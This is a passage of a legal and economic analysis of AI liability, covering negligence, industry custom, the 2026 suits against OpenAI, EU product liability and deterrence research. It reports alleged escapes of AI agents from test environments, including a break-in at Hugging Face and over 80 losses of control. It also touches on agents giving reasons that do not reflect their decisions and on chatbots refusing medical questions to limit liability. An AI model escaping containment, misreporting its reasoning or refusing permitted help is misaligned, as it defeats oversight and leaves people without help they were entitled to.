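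The gap is smaller in negligence law, because a claimant generally has to show only that a careful company would have foreseen the same kind of harm, not the exact chain of events. A developer may not foresee that its agents will break into a particular firm in a particular week, but it can expect that agents with strong hacking skills might escape from a badly secured test. California Attorney General Rob Bonta makes this argument in the state's suit over the break-in at Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment.

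Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns companies that jurors may treat unexpected conduct by an AI system as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards. Each public incident also makes it harder for the next developer to argue that a harm was unforeseeable. That argument is stronger when the kind of harm had not appeared in tests, research or earlier accidents.

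### Weighing a safeguard against the harm it prevents

To prove a breach, the claimant usually names a precaution the company did not take and argues that a reasonable company would have. The best-known test of that argument comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that sank in New York harbour with a cargo of flour. A group of barges broke loose after workers adjusted their ropes, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in one of them. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore the day before and nobody was aboard to notice the leak.

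Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was careless to leave it unattended. He compared the burden of the precaution (*B*) with the probability of an accident (*P*) and the size of the loss that would follow (*L*). Under the *Hand formula*, it is negligent to omit a precaution when

*B* < *P* × *L*

Hand concluded that in a crowded wartime harbour the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours.

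Few precautions remove a risk completely, so *P* in practice means the amount by which the precaution would lower the probability of harm. Suppose that a safeguard for an AI model costs $2 million and that the harm it guards against would cost $500 million. If the safeguard lowers the chance of that harm from 1% to 0.4%, a cut of 0.6 percentage points, it reduces the expected harm by 0.006 × $500 million, or $3 million. This is more than the safeguard costs, so a company that omitted it was negligent. The safeguard would break even if it cut the chance of harm by $2 million ÷ $500 million, or 0.4 percentage points.

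| Cut in the chance of harm | Expected saving | Is it negligent to omit the $2 million safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | $1 million | No |
| 0.4 points | $2 million | No, but only just |
| 0.6 points | $3 million | Yes |
| 1 point | $5 million | Yes |

Nobody knows which row of the table applies. Laboratory tests can supply part of the answer. They might show that the safeguard stops 60% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. If the chance of a successful attack without the safeguard is 1%, the safeguard cuts it by 0.6 percentage points, and the company was negligent. If the chance is only 0.5%, the cut is 0.3 points, and the company was not negligent. That chance depends on how many capable people will try to misuse the model, which laboratory tests can't measure.

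Past releases don't provide enough evidence to settle the question either. Suppose developers have released 50 similar models without a disaster. A statistician could then say with 95% confidence only that the chance of disaster is below about 6% per release, roughly fifteen times the break-even figure of 0.4%. Showing that the chance is below 0.4% would take about 750 releases without a disaster, and the calculation assumes that all 750 models are equally risky, but each generation can do more than the last. Two honest experts could estimate the safeguard's effect at 0.3 and 0.7 percentage points, and the verdict would depend on which of them the jury believed.

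The cost of a precaution can be uncertain too, since a safeguard that blocks dangerous requests will also block some legitimate ones. If legitimate users in the example lost help worth $1.5 million, the safeguard would cost $3.5 million in total, and a cut of 0.6 points would no longer justify it.

Hand himself had listed much the same factors in *Conway v. O'Brien* (1940) and remarked that in practice nobody could put numbers on them. American judges rarely give juries the formula, and usually ask them what a reasonably careful person would have done. The formula is more useful for showing what the two sides disagree about, and when the disagreement doesn't matter. If the missing precaution was an alarm system that would have cost $50,000, the break-even point falls to 0.01 percentage points, and a jury could find the company careless without a precise estimate. Claimants therefore have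 good reason to concentrate on cheap precautions that the company skipped, such as reading warnings. Courts may learn much less from these cases about expensive decisions, such as whether a developer should have delayed a release by six months.

Some harm also goes uncompensated under the formula. In the example, a 0.4% chance of disaster remains after the company installs the safeguard, which amounts to $2 million of expected harm. If the disaster then happens, and no further precaution would have been worth its cost, the victims bear the loss. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework for AI agents if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. Strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, would make the company pay.

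### What the rest of the industry does

Because probabilities are hard to estimate, courts often look at what other companies do. If most of a developer's competitors use a safeguard, it is evidently known and affordable, and the developer will need a good explanation for leaving it out. If none of them uses it, the safeguard may not be worth its cost, or every company may be saving money by leaving strangers exposed to the risk.

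Hand dealt with the second possibility in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two barges carrying coal had sunk in a gale off New Jersey in March 1928. Radio broadcasts had forecast the storm, but the tugs towing the barges had no working receivers, and few tug companies supplied them. Hand still found the tugs' owners liable, because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Custom is therefore evidence of reasonable care, but a court can reject it.

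OpenAI's response to California's suit shows how an AI company might defend itself by pointing to industry custom. A company spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In a negligence case, that argument could help the company if it meant that nobody had found a workable precaution. It could also hurt the company, because a danger the whole industry had identified was plainly foreseeable, and under *The T.J. Hooper* a court can find that all the laboratories did too little about it.

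Courts also have reasons to give custom less weight in AI than in older industries. There are so few frontier developers that a "custom" may be the practice of four or five competitors over a couple of years. Custom is also a better guide when the people at risk are customers who can take their business elsewhere, but a bystander whose systems an AI agent breaks into had no chance to bargain over how the developer ran its tests.

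A company's own policies can also be evidence. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies and continued experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient. American courts generally let juries hear about such policies but do not treat them as the standard of reasonable care. If they did, a company with demanding rules would be easier to sue than one with none.

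Courts have traditionally deferred much more to custom in medicine. In most American states, a doctor who followed the profession's customary practice was not negligent, whatever a jury thought of the practice. English law is similar. *Bolam v. Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957) protects a doctor who acts in line with a responsible body of medical opinion, but since *Bolitho v. City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) judges can reject an opinion that has no logical basis. American courts have sometimes rejected medical custom too. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington held eye specialists liable for not giving a young patient a cheap, harmless test for glaucoma, although the profession did not routinely test people under 40.

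The usual reasons for deferring to doctors are that they have long training, they owe professional duties to their patients, and jurors are badly placed to second-guess them. AI development is at least as hard for jurors to follow, but developers don't need a licence, owe no comparable professional duty to the people their models affect, and often disagree about which safeguards work. For now, a court would have little reason to give developers' customs as much weight as it gives doctors'.

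### Reasonable compared with whom

Negligence law compares a defendant's conduct with that of a reasonable person, who may be more careful than the average person. Rane notes that a reasonable person would not text while driving, even though the average person may sometimes do so. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a man built a haystack near his neighbour's property and ignored repeated warnings that it might catch fire. The haystack caught fire, and the English court judged him by what a prudent person would have done, regardless of whether he had honestly used his own best judgement. Likewise, a developer's sincere belief that its test environment was secure would be no defence if a careful developer would have checked.

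AI complicates the comparison because a court could examine either the company's conduct or the system's. It could ask what a careful developer would have done before release, or it could compare the system's decision with the one a human professional or a reasonably good AI system would have made in the same task.

These comparisons can give different answers. Suppose an AI system reads 10,000 scans and misses 20 tumours. Radiologists would have missed 50 on the same scans, and a rival AI system would have missed 10. A patient whose tumour the system missed sues. The system does better than the radiologists overall but worse than its rival. If almost any radiologist would have spotted this particular tumour, the comparison with radiologists depends on whether the court looks at all 10,000 scans or only the patient's. A court that asks what a careful developer would have done would need other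 evidence, such as how the company tested the system and what it told hospitals about its weak points.

The standard of a careful developer fits existing law best, since the defendant is the company and not its software. Some writers still want to judge the system's behaviour by human standards. Rane argues that AI researchers should make the conduct of a reasonable person an explicit goal for their models, and that the type of mistake matters as well as the number. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) argues that a company should answer for an AI system as it would for a human who did the same work. Otherwise it could escape liability by replacing staff with software. Air Canada tried to avoid liability in a similar way after its chatbot wrongly promised a customer a discount, arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected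 the argument.

Reed and colleagues think it is hard to judge an AI system's decisions the way a court would judge an employee's. A judge can ask what an employee knew and why they acted, and can draw on ordinary experience of how people think. An AI agent reaches decisions differently. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* explains that agents imitate causal reasoning, so they may confuse correlation with causation, and that they may accept risks their users would refuse. If asked, an agent will give plausible reasons for what it did, but these may not reflect how it reached the decision.

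Their interim proposal is the minimum performance level described earlier, for tasks with measurable results. A court could use such a figure as evidence of what to expect from a system that reads scans. It would be much less help with an agent that manages a company's purchasing for a month, because there is no agreed way to count the agent's mistakes. The court would then probably have to rely on the developer's conduct, including what it tested, whom it warned and how it monitored the agent.

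### Proving the cause and the loss

A claimant who proves a breach must also show that the harm would probably not have happened without it. In the earlier example, the safeguard would have lowered the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.4%, so it would have prevented six in ten disasters, and probably this one. If it would instead have lowered the chance from 2% to 1.4%, the cut would still be 0.6 percentage points, and the company would be just as negligent for omitting it. But the safeguard would have prevented only three in ten disasters, so a claimant with no other evidence would lose.

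Records of the incident can change those odds, for instance by showing that an attacker used the route the safeguard would have closed. For an AI system, these records are conversation transcripts, logs of the agent's actions and results of earlier tests, and the company usually holds most of them. American claimants can demand them before trial, but often only after the judge has refused to dismiss the case.

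A company has another argument if a user deliberately got round its model's safeguards. Courts sometimes treat deliberate wrongdoing as a new cause that relieves an earlier careless party of liability. They are less likely to do so when the precaution was meant to prevent exactly that wrongdoing. For example, a landlord who never repairs a broken lock may still be liable after a burglary. Developers know that people try to trick their models into ignoring restrictions, so a company would have a poor excuse if the trick had circulated publicly for months, and a better one if it was new and had taken an expert weeks to find. If the user who got round the safeguards was also the one harmed, many American courts would reduce the compensation to reflect the user's share of the fault.

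Several companies may also have contributed to the harm. Courts have long dealt with this. In *Carroll Towing*, the barge's owner shared the loss from the sinking with two other companies whose workers had mishandled the ropes. But those workers could see the ropes and the barges. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* describes a supply chain in which developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use them, while the businesses that adapt the models know the use but may have less technical skill. Commercial secrecy often keeps them from sharing what they know. Some risks arise only when the parts are combined. For example, a developer might know that its model sometimes deletes files it shouldn't, while a customer unaware of the problem gives the model access to a hospital's records.

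Each firm might then show that its own part looked reasonable given what it knew. Reed and colleagues suggest that regulators should divide responsibility by each firm's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm, while keeping the regulated firm that uses the AI primarily responsible. A court could weigh the same factors, but the parties would have to prove four more disputed facts about every firm in the chain.

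Finally, the claimant needs a loss that the law compensates. Physical injury and property damage qualify, but courts are more reluctant to compensate purely financial losses, and nobody can claim for a near miss. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Those incidents that harmed no one could not support a negligence claim, even if they revealed as much about the company's precautions as the incident that made the news.

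### The lawsuits of 2026

Governments and private claimants filed many suits against AI companies in 2026, most of them against OpenAI. The table lists the main ones. Everything in the complaints is an allegation until a court rules on it.

| Case | Legal basis | What the claimants want | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, filed 16 November | Unfair competition; public nuisance | Changes to OpenAI's practices, penalties, surrender of profits | Newly filed |
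| Eight other states, filed 14 October | Mainly consumer protection | Penalties and safeguards for ChatGPT | Pending in eight state courts |
| Florida, filed 1 June | Consumer protection, negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and others | Penalties, damages, changes to OpenAI's practices | Pending |
| Families and individuals in California | Negligence, among other claims | Accountability for deaths and mental health harms | 33 coordinated suits as of 1 December |

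Parts of California's complaint resemble a negligence case. It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards while testing experimental models, ignored or missed signs over several weeks that agents had escaped the test environment, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. OpenAI told Boone that since the incident it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would continue to work with the Attorney General's office. *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 23 November 2026) reported Bonta's defence of the suit but no ruling.

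But California sued under a statute against unfair competition and the law of public nuisance, which covers unreasonable interference with the rights of the community, rather than for negligence. These laws let the state seek penalties and a change in conduct without proving what any particular victim lost. A judge would still have to apply broad words such as "unfair" and "unreasonable" to OpenAI's past decisions, so the suit is also a test of governing AI by standards. If California wins, the court could order OpenAI to follow detailed rules for running its tests.

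The suits that eight states filed against OpenAI in October depend less on what counts as reasonable care. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe, particularly for children (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They are suing under consumer protection laws (AsiaOne, *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*, 2026) and want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026). OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it.

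To decide whether a company misled the public, a court can compare what the company said with what it knew. The court doesn't have to decide how safe a chatbot should be, so the states could win without a ruling that clarifies what reasonable care means. Iowa's suit goes somewhat further, with a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

Florida's suit and the private suits against OpenAI both directly raise the question of reasonable care. PPC Land (2026) lists negligence among the legal grounds in Florida's ten counts, and EPIC, a privacy organisation, says the state wants the court to find that OpenAI breached its duty of care to Florida consumers. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the private claimants, accuses OpenAI of negligence over the death of a 15-year-old and over harm to other users' mental health. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins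 San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counts the boy's case among 33 that the courts are handling together. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, published on 1 December, describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

Online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies on 12 November to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They want courts to act before further harm occurs, but negligence law is poorly suited to that aim because it normally compensates people for harm they have already suffered.

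### The European test of a defective product

In the European Union, people harmed by AI will soon have a claim that doesn't depend on how careful the company was. The new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI systems. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. The claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused harm. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is "entitled to expect" or that the law requires.

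A developer could install every safeguard required under the Hand formula and still have to pay damages, because the court examines the product rather than the developer's conduct. Among other things, the court considers how the maker presented the product, how people could be expected to use it, and how its ability to keep learning affects its safety. The maker of a defective component can also be liable. If several firms are liable, the victim can recover the full amount from any one of them.

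The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove parts of their case. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. A court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely.

But "entitled to expect" is a standard, and courts will have to decide how much safety it requires of an AI system. People might be entitled to expect medical advice from a chatbot to be as good as a doctor's. Companies will reply that they warn users about mistakes. A German court heard a similar argument in 2026, in a case about false statements in Google's AI search summaries. Schneier reports that the court held Google liable and rejected the defence that users know not to trust AI output blindly. If other courts agree, a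 general warning won't do much to lower what people are entitled to expect.

A company can still use foreseeability as a defence. It escapes liability if it proves that the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. This is harder to prove than the corresponding argument in negligence, because it depends on what anyone could have discovered rather than what a reasonable company would have known.

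Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that they don't use exclusively for work. A company in Hugging Face's position would instead have to prove fault under the ordinary law of a member state. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate 2022 proposal that would have made fault easier to prove in cases involving AI.

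## Whether the threat of a verdict makes firms careful

Damages compensate people after an accident, but lawmakers also hope that the prospect of paying damages will make companies more careful. A company that knows exactly how much care a court will demand can avoid liability by taking that much care, which usually costs less than paying for accidents. If the company has to guess, it may take too much care or too little, and if it never expects to pay, it may take none.

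### How a vague standard changes what a firm spends

Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, modelled a firm that must choose its level of care before it knows where a court will set the standard. The final version, Craswell and Calfee's *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986), appeared a year later. The firm in the model wants only to keep its expected costs as low as possible. At each level of care, those costs are

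*c* + *p* × *q* × *D*

where *c* is what the firm spends on care, *p* is the chance of an accident, *q* is the chance that a court then holds the firm liable, and *D* is the damages. Spending more on care lowers *p* and usually lowers *q* too.

Suppose a developer is about to release an AI model that could cause a $100 million accident. If the developer spends nothing on safeguards, the chance of the accident is 10%. Spending $3 million lowers the chance to 5%, and spending $5 million lowers it to 3.5%. The first $3 million prevents $5 million of expected harm, but the next $2 million prevents only $1.5 million, so spending $3 million is best for society and is what the Hand formula would require.

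| Spending on care | Cost to society (care plus expected harm) | Developer's cost under a clear standard | Under a mildly vague standard | Under a very vague standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10 million | $10 million | $9.5 million | $4 million (lowest) |
| $3 million | $8 million (lowest) | $3 million (lowest) | $5.5 million | $4.5 million |
| $5 million | $8.5 million | $5 million | $5.2 million (lowest) | $5.9 million |

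Under the clear standard, a court holds the developer liable if and only if it spent less than $3 million. Under the mildly vague standard, the chance of liability after an accident is 95% if the developer spent nothing, 50% if it spent $3 million and 5% if it spent $5 million. Under the very vague standard, the chances are 40%, 30% and 25%.

Under the clear standard, the developer spends the right amount. Under the mildly vague one, it spends $5 million, which is too much. The last $2 million prevents only $1.5 million of expected harm, but it saves the developer about $2.3 million in expected damages, mostly because the developer becomes very unlikely to be found liable. Under the very vague standard, the developer spends nothing, because spending $3 million would prevent $5 million of expected harm but lower its expected damages by only $2.5 million.

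Vagueness therefore has two opposite effects. A firm that may escape liability gains less than society does from preventing an accident, so it has a reason to do too little. But extra care also improves its chance of escaping the whole bill, which gives it a reason to do too much. At the level of care that is best for society, Calfee and Craswell show that a firm will want to do still more if

*q′* × *L* > (1 − *q*) × *L′*

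where *L* is the expected harm, and *q′* and *L′* are the rates at which the chance of liability and the expected harm rise as the firm becomes less careful. The left side is large when a small lapse greatly increases the chance of liability. The right side is large when the firm expects others to bear most of the extra harm.

Vagueness alone has to be extreme before the developer in the example neglects safety. Suppose the chance of liability is 80% if it spends nothing, 50% if it spends $3 million and 20% if it spends $5 million. The developer then spends $3 million, which is the right amount. If the 50% stays fixed, it spends nothing only when the chance of liability for doing so falls below 55%, at which point courts can hardly tell a careless firm from a careful one. The very vague standard produces neglect more easily because liability is unlikely at every level of spending, as it would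 be if victims often failed to sue or to prove their case.

A common remedy for a low chance of liability is to multiply the damages, so that a careless firm held liable one time in three is charged triple. Calfee and Craswell found that this sets damages too high when care also lowers the chance of liability. Under the very vague standard, the chance of liability is 30% at the best level of care, so the usual remedy would multiply damages by 3.3 and lead the developer to spend $5 million on care. Any multiplier between 1.2 and 3.2 would lead it to spend $3 million. Under the mildly vague standard, courts would have to reduce the damages, for example by a quarter. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, likewise concluded that a multiplier based on the average chance of punishment should generally be no higher than the traditional one, and may need to be lower. A court would need good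 estimates of every quantity in the example to choose the right multiplier.

The legal standard is probably vaguer for some of an AI developer's precautions than for others. A developer has a strong reason to fix a known security fault, because doing so makes a court much less likely to find it careless. Postponing a release would reduce its risk of liability less, since courts may seldom rule on such expensive decisions. Negligence law may therefore encourage cheap, well-documented checks much more than restraint over releases.

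The model also suggests that firms may take too little care to prevent the worst AI accidents. Calfee and Craswell found that, when courts are equally likely to err in either direction, neglect is most likely where the best level of care brings the risk almost to zero. The firm then has little expected liability left to avoid, so it has only a weak incentive to take extra care.

### What doctors, drivers and device makers did

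American military hospitals provide some of the best evidence that fear of lawsuits causes waste. Active-duty personnel can't sue for malpractice when military doctors treat them on a base, but their dependents and military retirees can. Everyone can sue over treatment at a civilian hospital. Frakes and Gruber (2019) used these differences to estimate how doctors behave when a patient can't sue, in *Defensive Medicine*.

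NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) describes a study of records covering nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013. The researchers compared active-duty patients treated on base, who couldn't sue, with those treated off base, who could. They used patients who could sue in both places to allow for other differences between the hospitals. They also studied closures of base hospitals, which moved many active-duty patients to places where they could sue. With both methods, patients who couldn't sue received about 5% less inpatient care. They also had 22% less diagnostic testing. The researchers found no evidence that these patients died or returned to hospital more often, though they did not consider this conclusive.

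Doctors seldom pay for the extra tests they order, but an AI developer pays for its own safeguards and so has less reason to overdo them. However, a developer can protect itself by making its chatbot refuse medical or legal questions. It may lose some customers, but much of the harm falls on the people who needed an answer. This kind of defensive behaviour seems more likely than excessive spending on safety research.

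Other studies of medicine have less consistent results. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) reviewed more than 100 findings and concluded that caps on damages for pain and suffering generally reduce the amount of care and spending without harming patients, but that the evidence on diagnostic tests is mixed. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members have an interest in such caps, supported the review.

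*The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found instead that hospitals had more preventable mishaps after states capped damages. An earlier version, as the legal scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom described it in Jotwell, compared five states that introduced caps between 2003 and 2005 with 26 that didn't, and found that avoidable injuries rose by 10% to 15%. Most of the injuries were not serious enough to kill, and the rise was gradual, so research that looked only at deaths or at the first years after a reform could have missed it. The study relied on hospital billing records, which leave out some injuries. Still, the findings from military hospitals don't rule out deterrence, because lawsuits could both prevent some mistakes and cause unnecessary tests.

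Research on drivers also tests deterrence. From the 1970s, some American states adopted no-fault insurance, under which a driver's own insurer pays for injuries regardless of who caused the crash, and victims can sue only if their injuries or costs pass a threshold. If the threat of a lawsuit makes people drive carefully, these laws should have led to more crashes. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) studied all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. Most no-fault states made insurance compulsory at the same time, so the study used a sample chosen to separate the effects of the two changes. It estimated that limiting lawsuits raised road deaths by about 6%, equivalent to between 2,400 and 3,200 deaths a year nationwide.

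The estimate was smaller and no longer statistically significant when the analysis covered only the four-year window around each change. Jotwell counts nearly a dozen attempts to answer the question and calls the evidence mixed. There is also reason to expect a small effect on deaths in particular. The thresholds generally still allowed families to sue over a death, so any increase would have to come from people driving less carefully in general.

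Lawsuits may affect drivers less than they would affect an AI company, because drivers risk their own lives and mostly carry insurance. But drivers know quite well what a court will consider careless, while an AI developer may be unable to tell which of its decisions would lead to a verdict against it.

Liability can also discourage useful products, as happened with medical implants in the 1990s. Vitek, the leading maker of a jaw implant, went bankrupt in 1990 after widespread problems with the product. Many patients then sued DuPont, a chemical company that had supplied a material for the implant and had far more money. Suppliers began to withdraw from the whole implant market, including heart valves and replacement joints.

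*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after the bankruptcy, excluding the two kinds of implant at the centre of the lawsuits. Implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. American firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere. The suppliers' own innovation did not decline. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that took no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

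DuPont could abandon implants because they brought in only a small part of its income. A company whose main business is developing AI models can't leave its market as easily, but it could stop selling access to hospitals, or to start-ups that might go bankrupt and leave it as the only defendant worth suing. Galasso and Luo name AI and robotics as fields where this might happen. Their result is therefore better evidence of how liability could affect businesses that depend on large AI suppliers than of how much care those suppliers would take.

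The damage to innovation appears smaller when people sue a device's maker instead of its supplier. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. During major lawsuits, which lasted about seven years on average, a defendant became roughly 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new product in the category under dispute. Applications recovered after the litigation ended, other categories were unaffected, and patenting didn't slow down. Devices that companies introduced during and after a lawsuit also caused fewer deaths and injuries than earlier ones. This is evidence that lawsuits deter unsafe products as well as delaying new ones. It probably applies to AI developers better than the research on drivers does, because the defendants were large companies making complex products. But seven years is a long wait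 for safer products when several generations of AI models may appear in that time.

### Harm that damages cannot deter

All these studies concern accidents that courts see often and that defendants or their insurers can usually pay for. A firm that can't pay for the harm it causes, which economists call *judgment-proof*, has less reason to prevent that harm.

Suppose the standard in the example is perfectly clear and requires $3 million of care, but the developer has only $20 million in assets and no insurance. A 10% chance of losing everything costs it an expected $2 million, so it would rather take that chance than spend the $3 million. It would comply only if it had more than $30 million to lose.

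Harm that is hard to trace creates the same problem. A developer that could pay the full $100 million would still skip the safeguard if victims of its carelessness had less than a 30% chance of winning a case against it. A person who loses money to fraud, for instance, may never learn that the criminal used an AI model, let alone which one. Even in medicine, where patients know which hospital treated them, Jotwell reports that only about 2% of people injured by negligent care bring a claim.

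The largest AI developers could pay for many ordinary accidents. But *Your AI Breaks It?*, an article in the magazine Noema by Touro University law professor Gabriel Weil, considers a system that kills a million people. Even if a court valued each life at only $1 million, the damages would come to $1 trillion, which would bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance. Weil points out that once damages exceed what the company and its insurance can pay, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm might be.

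The threat of a verdict can still deter firms from causing irreversible harm, since courts regularly award damages for deaths. But the threat has to work the first time. After an ordinary accident, a court can identify the mistake and other firms can correct it. A developer that underestimates the risk of a pandemic or of losing control of its systems may cause a disaster that no later ruling can help repair. And no one can recover a dangerous model once its weights have spread across the internet.

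Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations that determine whether society should rely on liability or on safety regulation:

- whether the companies or the authorities know more about the risk
- whether the companies could pay for the full harm
- how likely the victims are to sue
- what each system costs to run

Developers usually know more about their models than officials do, which favours liability because liability lets developers choose the precautions. This advantage is smaller for rare disasters, about which even developers know little. Liability can deal reasonably well with a chatbot that gives one person harmful advice, since the victim can often identify the company and the company can pay. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, however, the company could not pay for the harm, and investigators might never trace it to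 the company. Here Shavell's second and third considerations strongly favour requirements that apply before any harm occurs.

### Ways to strengthen liability

Weil thinks liability can do much more. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024), he disagrees with Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who say liability should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. He argues that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers create risks for other people. But he accepts that current American law falls short because it requires proof of negligence and strictly limits *punitive damages*, which courts award on top of compensation to punish or deter.

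Weil's first proposed change is strict liability. People who blast with dynamite or keep a tiger must pay for the harm they cause even if they took every reasonable precaution, and Weil would treat frontier AI development the same way. In the example, strict liability would make the developer's costs equal to society's, at $10 million, $8 million or $8.5 million. The developer would therefore spend $3 million however unsure it was about what a court would call reasonable. It would also have a reason to release fewer risky models, because it would pay even for the harm that remains after reasonable care.

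Strict liability still does nothing about harm that a company can't pay for, and can make that problem worse. The developer in the example needs more than $60 million in assets before strict liability leads it to spend $3 million on care, compared with $30 million under a clear negligence standard. The threshold is higher because the developer still has to pay whenever an accident happens, whereas under negligence spending the $3 million frees it from liability.

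Critics can also argue that companies collect only part of the benefit their products bring to society, so making them pay for all of the harm could keep useful products off the market. The withdrawal of implant suppliers suggests this danger is real. Courts might also hesitate to call AI development "abnormally dangerous", because they usually reserve that label for uncommon activities, and although training frontier models is still uncommon, many people use them. And if courts no longer ask whether a developer was careful, they will set no precedents about which precautions careful developers take.

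Compulsory insurance would address the problem of firms that can't pay. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring oil and gas drillers to buy insurance for damage beyond their own assets. *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) reports that small drillers then broke water protection rules noticeably less often, while large ones, which already had more to lose, hardly changed. Many small drillers cut production, and those with the worst environmental records left the market. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records.

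But insurance can also make people careless, because someone else pays for their mistakes. Cohen and Dehejia estimated that each fall of one percentage point in the share of uninsured drivers raised road deaths by about 2%. *On the Road Again*, a study of American states from 1982 to 2006, found that road deaths also tended to rise when states increased the minimum cover.

The difference between drillers and drivers probably comes from what their insurers could observe. Texas insurers set premiums partly by a driller's safety record, but a car insurer seldom sees how carefully a customer drives. An insurer of frontier AI could inspect a developer's security and testing, but it would have few past accidents on which to base a premium. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes a version of Weil's plan in which the required insurance cover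 rises with a model's dangerous capabilities. Someone would then have to measure those capabilities, and the difficulty of doing so led lawmakers to use compute thresholds.

No insurer could cover the very worst disasters. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil therefore proposes punitive damages when a smaller accident came close to something much worse. The company would pay for the larger disaster in advance, through damages it can afford, because the disaster itself would bankrupt it.

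Suppose that releasing a model creates a 1% chance of an accident costing $10 million and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from the disaster is $10 million. If the company could pay only when the smaller accident happened, which is 1% of the time, the court would have to add $10 million ÷ 0.01, or $1 billion, to the $10 million in compensation. The right addition would be $100 million if the chance of disaster were 1 in a million, and $10 billion if it were 1 in 10,000. The court would have to choose among these figures without any record of past disasters, and experts could easily disagree by a factor of 100.

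American law would also have to change. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the example is 100 times the compensation. The proposal works only if a victim has a claim, as Hugging Face would if it proved its losses, so it would not cover escapes that harmed nobody.

Another objection is that companies would work to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the risk of a disaster. They might stop a model from causing minor damage that would have alerted people to a deeper fault. Weil acknowledges this danger and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the smaller harm would also make the disaster less likely. Better containment of agents during testing would probably meet that condition,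 while a filter that stops a chatbot from insulting customers would not. This limit would reduce the problem, but a court would have to decide how much each precaution lowers the risk of an event that has never happened.

Even with these changes, liability would work best alongside regulation. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) shows that using both is generally better, because regulators know too little to require exactly the right precautions and companies sometimes escape paying for the harm they cause. Regulation can demand a minimum level of care from every company, including those that could never pay, while liability gives companies that can pay a reason to do more where the minimum is too low. The minimum can be a broad standard rather than a set of detailed rules. A regulator can judge a developer's testing against such a standard before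 anyone suffers harm, which a negligence court normally can't do. Financial regulators have similarly supervised banks and insurers by broad principles.

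## How principles-based financial regulation performed

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised banks, insurers and other financial firms from 2001 to 2013 and became the best-known advocate of *principles-based regulation*. Under this approach, regulators rely mainly on principles and leave firms to work out how to meet them. The FSA applied the same principles to small insurance sellers and the largest banks in London but supervised them very differently. The financial crisis that began in 2007 showed the consequences.

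### Eleven principles and several thousand pages

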